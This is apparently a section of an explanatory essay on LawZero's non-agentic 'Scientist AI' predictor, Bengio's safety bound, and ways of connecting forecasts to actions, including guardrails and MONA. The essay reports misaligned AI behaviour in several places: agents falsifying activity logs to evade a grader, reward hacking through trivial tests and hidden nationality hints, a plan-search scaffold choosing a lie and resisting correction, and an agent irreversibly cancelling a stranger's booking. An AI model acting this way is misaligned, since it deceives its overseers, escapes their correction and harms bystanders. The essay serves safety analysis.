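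This definition of danger is based on harm, so it avoids the need to define an AI system's goals and beliefs precisely, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats as an open task. It also doesn't distinguish a predictor that schemes from one that causes harm out of ignorance.

But if the prior and the records both miss a hazard, a predictor that matches the posterior will count as safe no matter how much damage it does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, argues that a prior chosen by the designer is part of the system under evaluation, and recommends judging the system by the beliefs of the designer or a third party. For the Scientist AI, this could mean that a regulator uses its own estimates of the remaining harm.

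A perfect copy of the posterior might not be safe even by its own estimates, because small risks can add up over many releases. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the ideal guardrail keeps the total harm within A_safe.

### The theorem and its proof

Training starts from a network whose numbers are random. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, so that the predictors in a band fit the posterior about equally well. They then define two quantities:

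- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose that at most three predictors in a million are dangerous in any band at the start, and that training never raises a band's share more than tenfold. Then at most 30 in a million are dangerous in any band at any later step. Training moves predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, so the overall share is an average over the bands with changing weights. An average of numbers that are all 30 or less can't exceed 30, and this completes the proof. In symbols, with B for a band and ν_t for the probabilities at step t,

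Σ ν_t(dangerous | B) · ν_t(B) ≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ ν_t(B) = C_bad · R_shell

because the probabilities of the bands sum to one.

The proof does not rely on the Bayesian posterior's honesty, the labeling of training text or consequence-invariance. The same inequality would hold for a system that developers rewarded for manipulating people, though C_bad would be enormous. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad a trillion, the theorem would show only that the probability is at most 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is algebra once one accepts the limit on C_bad. The safety case therefore depends on their reasons for thinking that R_shell and C_bad are both small.

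### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Their argument about R_shell starts from the observation that some serious harms require many errors that all point the same way. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually do severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at first. Each user has 100 turns of conversation where safety is at stake, and the guardrail must wrongly approve the reply at every one. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be

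0.01^10000 = 10^−20000

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% merely illustrative and stress that the theorem does not assume independence.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, in which a predictor's errors are an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible question. Suppose there are a million dimensions, 10,000 of them matter for the harm, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, 1% of the arrow's squared length lies in those 10,000 dimensions. If a predictor is dangerous only when that percentage reaches 2%, the formula gives a share of dangerous predictors below 10^−849.

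The result depends mostly on the number of dimensions. If a predictor's errors could vary in only 100 independent ways, one of them harmful, the average would again be 1%, but the same formula would show only that fewer than 83% of predictors reach 2%.

The argument that C_bad is small starts from the quantities training uses to adjust a network, such as its current errors and the slope of the loss. None of these measures whether the predictor is dangerous, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if danger happened to be correlated with one of them. Bengio and colleagues expect such correlations to be limited because consequence-invariance removes the direct signal.

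In the November 2025 talk, Bengio had similarly claimed that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. In a report on scheming, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed an opposing counting argument, that schemers may outnumber other systems because a schemer could have almost any goal. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes that argument. The two counts disagree partly because Bengio's counts patterns of answers, while the one Carlsmith discussed counts possible goals. Neither count determines how often training produces each kind of system.

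### One cause for many errors

The chatbot calculation treats the judgments as independent, but one network makes all of them using the same internal computations. Suppose one predictor in a million tends to treat friendly replies as harmless, which gives it a 99.99% chance of misjudging each dangerous turn. Its chance of misjudging all 10,000 is about 37%. The share of dangerous predictors would then be at least one in 2.7 million, far larger than 10^−20000.

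A predictor's ignorance could have the same effect. A half-trained predictor might not have learned that a chatbot's reply can affect a user's health. It would then estimate the same harm whether the scaffold released the reply or withheld it. The difference would be zero, so the guardrail would approve all 10,000 replies, even though no part of the predictor was optimizing for harm.

Untrained predictors may have this fault too. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting every estimate near 50% helps, since a dangerous misjudgment might require an unusually low estimate of harm. That would be true if the guardrail blocked any reply above a fixed level of risk, but the theorem's guardrail compares two estimates and releases the reply if both are close to 50%. If the chatbot is harmful enough, most untrained predictors could therefore be dangerous, which would put R_shell close to one and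 make the bound useless.

R_shell is the actual share of dangerous predictors, so it already includes errors with a common cause. Bengio and colleagues concede that dangerous predictors might not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where a predictor can vary widely with little effect on its loss. Their main defense is that training includes questions about harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimates harm will have a high loss. That defense doesn't support the theorem as stated, because R_shell is taken from the worst of all the bands, including those of high-loss predictors. But the appendix also bounds each band separately, and developers could apply that version to the low-loss bands where a finished predictor would be.

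### The missing low-loss predictors

R_shell describes networks before training, when they almost never have a low loss. Random guessing on 1,000 yes-or-no questions would get at least 900 right less than once in 10^159 attempts, and a useful predictor must do better than that on far more questions. So researchers can't estimate how many good predictors are dangerous by generating random networks until some turn out to be good.

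C_bad is hard to estimate for the same reason. It compares trained predictors with untrained ones that happen to be equally accurate, and in practice nobody will ever see an untrained predictor that accurate. The two groups might also work differently inside, because training builds a network up gradually and may favor general-purpose mechanisms, which a network that is accurate by luck need not contain.

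Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. They suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states of a system have a given energy, with loss in place of energy. They also suggest adding noise to the training steps, so that training explores many networks with similar losses instead of settling on one.

### An inner optimizer that predicts well

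The most direct challenge to the claim that C_bad is small is the possibility of an inner optimizer, a trained model that itself performs optimization. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analyzed this possibility in 2019 and called such a model a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it may pursue a different objective from the one its developers trained it on.

According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this can happen to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including a next-word predictor. A network that must handle varied inputs may do better by searching for a good answer than by memorizing one for each. The inner objective that guides this search has to match the training objective only on the training data. The book compares this to evolution, which in a sense optimized people to leave offspring, though people pursue pleasure, love and curiosity.

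Suppose one in a trillion untrained predictors with a given loss contains an inner optimizer with a harmful goal. If training favored predictors that search, because searching improves prediction, it might make the harmful ones ten billion times more common. The bound for that band would then be 1%. Training would have made the harmful goal more common without rewarding it, because the goal came with a useful ability.

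An inner optimizer also weakens the argument from coordination. Bengio and colleagues compare a difficult harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack, which a system can reliably find only with some signal that it is getting closer. Their training provides no such signal. But an inner optimizer could use its own model of the world to search for the harmful outcome while answering questions. Training would then need to supply only the ability to search and a goal that made no difference on the training data, instead of finding the 10,000 errors one by one.

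Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor that exactly matched the posterior would give the posterior's answers, whatever was going on inside it. They add that before training reaches that point, an inner optimizer that did not appear in the system's explanations would need coordinated errors, which raise the training loss. They also argue that the predictor has no memory between queries, which makes long plans harder to carry out.

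The lack of memory is a limited obstacle, because the same network answers every query and could follow the same policy each time. The penalty for errors may also be small. If training drew equally on a billion questions, 10,000 bad answers that each added 5 to the loss would raise the average loss by only 0.00005. With the required share of safety questions, errors about harm in general would raise the average a lot, but errors about one narrow kind of harm would raise it much less.

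An appendix gives a weaker result that does not assume the limit on C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and its guardrail approaches the ideal one. The result does not establish how much computing power is enough. Bengio and colleagues note that a predictor with finite training may remain overconfident on rare questions, and a catastrophe could depend on one of those.

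Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, make the stronger claim that the design "removes incentives" for the predictor to manipulate people. This describes the training signal well if developers follow the rule. The theorem addresses whether the trained network also lacks a tendency to manipulate people, but it gives only a bound that depends on two unknown quantities. Lu and Bengio also recommend surrounding the predictor with independent checks and monitoring.

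### How researchers could test the assumptions

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and record their losses. They would then search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute the claim. Finding dangerous predictors among the trained networks would only show that the bound as a whole is not small, since either R_shell or C_bad could be responsible.

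A related test would look for the accidental correlations that would make C_bad large. Researchers would take predictors with similar losses and check whether quantities available to training, such as the slope of the loss, reveal which are dangerous. If they did, training could concentrate on the dangerous ones.

Finding no dangerous predictors would be much less informative. If researchers trained 1,000 predictors and none was dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that the true share was below about 0.3%. Bengio and colleagues agree that experiments can refute the assumption but cannot certify it without an argument about the structure of the errors. The researchers would also need a substitute for the definition of danger, which refers to an exact posterior that nobody can compute. For the chatbot, they might use psychiatrists' judgments, though this would miss any harm the psychiatrists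 also overlooked.

### Harms outside the theorem

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee." The result covers the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse by people, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

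Leaving out one-off mistakes matters for forecasts that many people read, because the argument that dangerous predictors are rare applies to harms that need many errors or very large ones. A newspaper can start a bank run with a single forecast. If the predictor slightly underestimates the effect of printing 90%, that one error may be enough for the guardrail to let the forecast through.

Bengio and colleagues also set aside attacks in which someone chooses the training records, or the prior, so that the posterior itself leads to harm. They consider this difficult to do and unlikely to happen by accident. Contextualization gives some protection, though less if the attacker can corrupt the program that does it.

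The theorem covers only a single predictor. Each guardrail compares releasing one answer with withholding it, so it counts only the harm that answer would add. Two rival newspapers could each publish a forecast that passed its own guardrail, and together the forecasts could start a run. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the guarantee holds when several such predictors interact.

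## Adding action back

Bengio and colleagues note that a system built around their predictor may be an agent even though the predictor is not. A forecast is useful only if a person or a program acts on it, and whoever acts has a goal. There are at least four ways to connect forecasts to actions:

| Arrangement | Where the goal sits | Incentive that returns |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the forecast and decides | In the person, or the organization they work for | The operator may profit from steering people with forecasts |
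| Program code searches for the plan with the best predicted result | In the line of code that ranks plans | The code picks whatever scores highest, including manipulation |
| The predictor vetoes an agent's actions | In the agent | The agent gains by getting its actions past the check |
| An agent trains one step at a time on an overseer's forecast of value | In the overseer's judgment | The agent gains by making each step look good to the overseer |

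### Doctors who act on accurate forecasts

An accurate forecast can do harm even when a person makes the decision, which seems the most cautious choice. This can happen even if everyone involved means well and the model has no incentive to influence anything. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because the side effects are severe. It decides to treat only the patients it expects to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors get low forecasts, so the hospital stops treating them, but these were the patients radiotherapy was helping, because it works better on fast-growing tumors.

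In an example with invented numbers, half the patients have slow-growing tumors and a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumors and a 40% chance with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so an accurate model forecasts 60% for the first group and 40% for the second. If the hospital now treats only patients with forecasts above 50%, ten more patients in every hundred die within six months.

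Hospitals often judge such models by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withdrawing the treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam's group call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They prove when this happens in a simple setting, where the model splits patients into two groups by one yes-or-no feature. Doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose forecast exceeds a threshold. The model is self-fulfilling if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group. It is harmful if the new policy takes the treatment away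 from a group it helps or gives it to a group it hurts. The radiotherapy model meets both conditions. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on old records, so greater accuracy on those records would not have protected the patients.

A helpful model can look like a failure for the same reason. Suppose half the patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and the other half 10%, and none of them takes a preventive drug. Doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group, which lowers that group's risk to 15%. The number of heart attacks falls by half, but the AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56, so the hospital might withdraw the model.

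Checking calibration gives a better warning. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a forecast of 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any treatment that affects the outcome. The radiotherapy model would fail this check, since only 20% of the patients with a forecast of 40% now survive. But if the hospital then retrained the model, the new forecast would be 20%, which would be correct for as long as the hospital kept withholding the treatment.

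These examples are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't estimate how many real hospitals have made this mistake. But in simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The researchers recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Separate forecasts for treated and untreated patients would also have prevented the mistake by showing that radiotherapy doubles survival in the group the hospital stopped treating.

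### Operators who profit from steering people

The hospital in that example wanted its patients to do well. Other operators may gain from changing what people do, even if their model isn't rewarded for it. In 2022 Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner introduced the term "performative power", which Fybish and Susnjak describe as a measure of a firm's impact on people's behavior. A firm with a lot of this power can use predictive models to steer a population toward more profitable outcomes.

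The newspaper in the earlier example has this power over the bank because its choice between two honest forecasts changes the chance of a run by 80 percentage points. An owner who had bet against the bank's shares would want to publish the higher forecast, but that would have little effect if nobody read the newspaper.

Operators can also mislead people about which model they use. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) analyzes institutions that disclose one model and deploy another. A lender might publish a scoring formula that rewards saving, wait for applicants to save more, and then use a different formula to set their interest rates.

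Even well-meaning operators have to decide whether to use such power. Fybish and Susnjak report two opposing views described by the researcher Khosrowi, who finds neither satisfactory. One view is that a forecast's good effects can count in its favor, but people may stop trusting a model that its owners have adjusted to produce them. The other is that modelers should counteract the effects of their forecasts, which could mean giving up benefits such as fewer hospital readmissions.

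### Searching for the best plan

A developer could remove the person and let a scaffold decide. The scaffold generates plans, asks the predictor what each would achieve, and carries out

a* = argmax_a Q(G | do(a))

which means the plan a that gives the goal G the highest predicted probability. Suppose a hospital sets G to "next year's recorded recovery rate for pneumonia exceeds 90%", and an honest predictor gives these forecasts:

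| Plan | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 20% |
| Send nurses to check on patients at home | 45% |
| Falsely tell the sickest patients that another hospital would treat them better | 85% |

All three forecasts are correct, and the predictor would have given the same numbers to someone trying to prevent the lie. The scaffold picks the lie because it has the highest number, and it would change its plan if the hospital changed the target. Because the scaffold chooses actions for the outcomes it expects, the scaffold and the predictor together form an agent that manipulates people.

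A program that generates many plans and keeps improving the most promising ones could come across the lie without anyone deliberately putting it on the list. It might also find that the chance of success rises to 88% if staff can't edit the program before the end of the year, because they might otherwise change the target. The scaffold would then protect itself from correction, even though the predictor has no goal of surviving. Yudkowsky saw this kind of danger in Karnofsky's planning tools.

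The hospital could tell the scaffold to reject any plan likely to deceive patients. That would rule out this lie, but the scaffold would then look for the best plan the rule doesn't cover, such as recording some pneumonia deaths under another diagnosis.

Searching also favors plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true 50% chance of success, and the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest forecast will average about 66%, or about 74% if there are a million plans. An exact Bayesian posterior would already account for this, but a trained network only approximates the posterior. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the forecast for the chosen plan is right, especially if the search covers plans unlike anything in the training data.

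Such an agent has one advantage over an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its goal is written in the code, where an auditor can read it and its owner can change it, whereas a goal that training has produced inside a network may be hard to find. LawZero's requirement of explicit, audited criteria relies on the goal being readable. But an auditor who reads the hospital's target will see nothing wrong with it, because the trouble appears only in the plans it leads to.

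### Checking an agent's actions

LawZero also proposes using the predictor to supervise agents, so that it evaluates plans without choosing among them. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes installing a patch for a software flaw. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Ordinary software then compares these estimates with preset limits and allows the action, asks a person or blocks it.

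Checking before the agent acts is useful because some actions can't be undone. Lu and Bengio describe a user who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's place, and tested this by removing the first person on the waitlist. The user told it to reverse the change, but it couldn't. A predictor that foresaw the cancellation could have blocked it. An ordinary permission check in the booking system could also have blocked it, with much less work.

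In this arrangement, the agent may benefit from evading the check. During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents found a shortcut to the answers and believed that an automated grader would reject answers obtained that way. Some developed methods to make their activity records show a different command from the one they had run. According to Lu and Bengio, about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. The grader checked only the answers, but a predictor that relied on a falsified record could perfectly forecast the effects of the recorded command instead of the real one, and approve the action.

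How well a checker prevents harm also depends on how the agent chooses its proposals. Suppose the checker misses one harmful action in a thousand. If 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful by accident, about one proposal in 100,000 will be both harmful and approved. But if the checker's errors are independent, an agent that keeps resubmitting variations of one harmful action has a 63% chance of getting it approved within 1,000 attempts. Suspending the agent after a few rejections would help, as long as the agent can't practice on a copy of the checker.

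Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient outside filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or answers from harmless ones for some AI systems.

### Small risks, inaction and capable checkers

The guardrail checks actions one at a time and blocks any that would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more. Suppose α is 0.1, the chance of a catastrophe starts at one in a million, and an agent takes 100 actions that each raise the log-odds by just under 0.1. If these increases add up, the chance ends at about 2%. After 140 such actions, it exceeds 50%. The guardrail may allow every one of them, because it measures each increase from the risk created by the earlier actions.

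Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting the total by dividing a risk budget among the releases. With a total budget of 0.1 for 10,000 actions, each action could add only 0.00001. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe, the predictor would have to detect an increase of about one in 100 billion, which is probably far beyond what a trained network can do. A budget seems more workable for systems that take few consequential actions.

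Relying on a veto also means assuming that doing nothing is safe. Suppose an agent has taken a hospital's records system offline to install a patch, and leaving it offline carries a 10% risk of harming a patient. The agent proposes a quick repair with a 9% risk, while restoring the old system would carry a 1% risk. A rule against any action with a risk above 5% would block the repair and leave the system offline, the worst of the three options. LawZero's guardrail compares acting with not acting, so it would approve the quick repair, although restoring the old system is much safer. Bengio and colleagues say an agent needs a cautious default action for such cases. Somebody has to work out that default in advance, and for an unfamiliar emergency, that may be as hard as planning the original task.

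The checker must understand the action well enough to foresee the harm. In the 2025 paper, Bengio's group accepted that a guardrail has to be about as capable as the system it oversees. One reason to use the untrusted agent anyway is that judging a plan is often easier than coming up with it, so a predictor could be good at checking plans without being good at proposing them. The advantage is smaller when a plan's danger lies in a detail that only an expert would notice.

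Lu and Bengio recommend additional safeguards, including limits on the agent's permissions and a one-way monitoring channel that the agent can't write to. These measures don't depend on the predictor's forecasts, so some of them may work when the forecasts are wrong.

### Training an agent on forecasts instead of results

Developers could also train the agent in a way that gives it less reason to deceive anyone over a long task. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Because ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards, an agent can learn a plan whose early steps pay off much later, even if nobody understands the plan. MONA gives credit only for the current step. The agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

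r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where s is the current situation, r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer gives this score without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but training favors a step only if it looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues applied the causal-diagram test for incentives to both methods. Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control all later situations and rewards, while MONA restricts this incentive to the current step. The overseer's approval is part of that step, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

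The researchers tested MONA in three settings designed to reward cheating over several steps. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It could earn one point if the tests were correct, even if they covered little of the problem, and another if the code passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on better, held-back tests. Across ten training runs for each method, the models trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the held-back tests.

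The difference comes from which rewards each method counts when training the first step, writing the tests. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the code then earns 1 point after easy tests but only 0.6 after thorough ones. Ordinary training counts the rewards from both steps, which total 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it reinforces writing easy tests. MONA counts only the first step's reward, which is 1 either way, so it doesn't favor easy tests.

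The second setting involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, while another model penalized any mention of it. The first model then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1, but the decisions were more accurate than was possible without knowing the nationality. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone. For example, it described the same finances favorably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply. The models trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without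 using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect them.

This shows that an agent can pass a check and still do what the check was meant to prevent, but it is weaker evidence that the check taught the agent to hide. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still used hints. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

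The third setting was a simple grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both, since a second point was worth up to 100 extra steps. An agent trained with MONA and an accurate approval score pushed in one box, as intended. With noisier approval scores, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well. The researchers could still find a planning horizon that worked without cheating, but longer horizons made cheating more likely.

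### Where the approval comes from

MONA stops working if the approval score depends on real results. In a variation of the loan experiment, a frozen model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the quality of that decision was used as the approval score. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, and the frozen model responded to the hints.

An honest forecast of the results can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how useful each rewritten application will be. The traders notice the hidden hint and correctly predict a high reward, so the overseer approves a trick without understanding it. A Scientist AI asked to predict the reward would do the same. Training would then favor whichever step had the best forecast, as the plan-searching scaffold did. The overseer would need to ask a different question, such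 as whether a loan officer would still approve of the text after learning why it worked.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply. Developers have to keep each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't cause a disaster by itself. The method only removes a reward for long-term cheating, so a model that learned to cheat this way elsewhere might keep doing it.

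The drawback is that agents won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder. An overseer who scored each move by how promising it looked would probably have discouraged it.

In January 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems, partly because they thought people could still detect and correct cheating before it caused catastrophic harm. The OpenAI incident makes it look less certain that people can detect cheating in time. Staff noticed some unauthorized communication between agents in May 2026, but according to Lu and Bengio a broader investigation began only on July 19. It is unclear whether MONA would have helped, because its experiments with language models had just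 two steps and nobody has shown that it keeps an agent useful over the long tasks where such incidents occur.

### Whether developers would accept the restrictions

Most of these restrictions make a system slower or less effective, so competitors may gain by leaving them out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. An agent can act immediately, while a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and decide. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because they can learn more efficiently by choosing their own experiments, data and computations.

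Developments in 2026 support the first reason. Lu and Bengio describe a shift from chatbots to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it, and the gym case suggests that people now use them for everyday errands. Human review of every step is becoming impractical. In the OpenAI incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 146 eight-hour days to review at one minute each. But some valuable uses of AI don't require an agent. A forecast may be enough for a doctor who wants a diagnosis or a scientist who wants to know which theory the data favor.

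The second reason is harder to assess, because no one has trained a Scientist AI that researchers could compare with an agent of similar size. LawZero's training method gives up some of the advantage Gwern describes, because the predictor learns from a fixed set of records and can't seek out the evidence that would help it most during training. People or a scaffold could choose new experiments between training runs, which would recover part of the advantage, though more slowly.

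LawZero replies that its predictor can be useful even if other companies keep building agents. *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes how the design would watch, judge and block models that companies already run. This answers the claim that predictors must replace agents to matter, because a company could keep its agents and might pay for a check that prevents expensive accidents.

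But supervision could roughly double the computing bill if the checker is about as large as the agent and examines every action. It would also interrupt harmless work. If the checker wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, with independent errors, an agent that needed 100 approvals would finish without interruption only about 37% of the time. The pressure to build unrestricted agents would then become pressure to weaken the veto, and companies would be tempted to raise the risk threshold or exempt routine actions. Regulators or insurers could resist this by setting minimum standards, though they would need evidence about which thresholds prevent accidents.

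A good predictor could also make agents easier to build. If it can forecast the effects of another system's plans well enough to supervise that system, it can probably rank plans for a scaffold too. A company with access to the predictor could remove the veto and add a search program without retraining it or giving it a goal.
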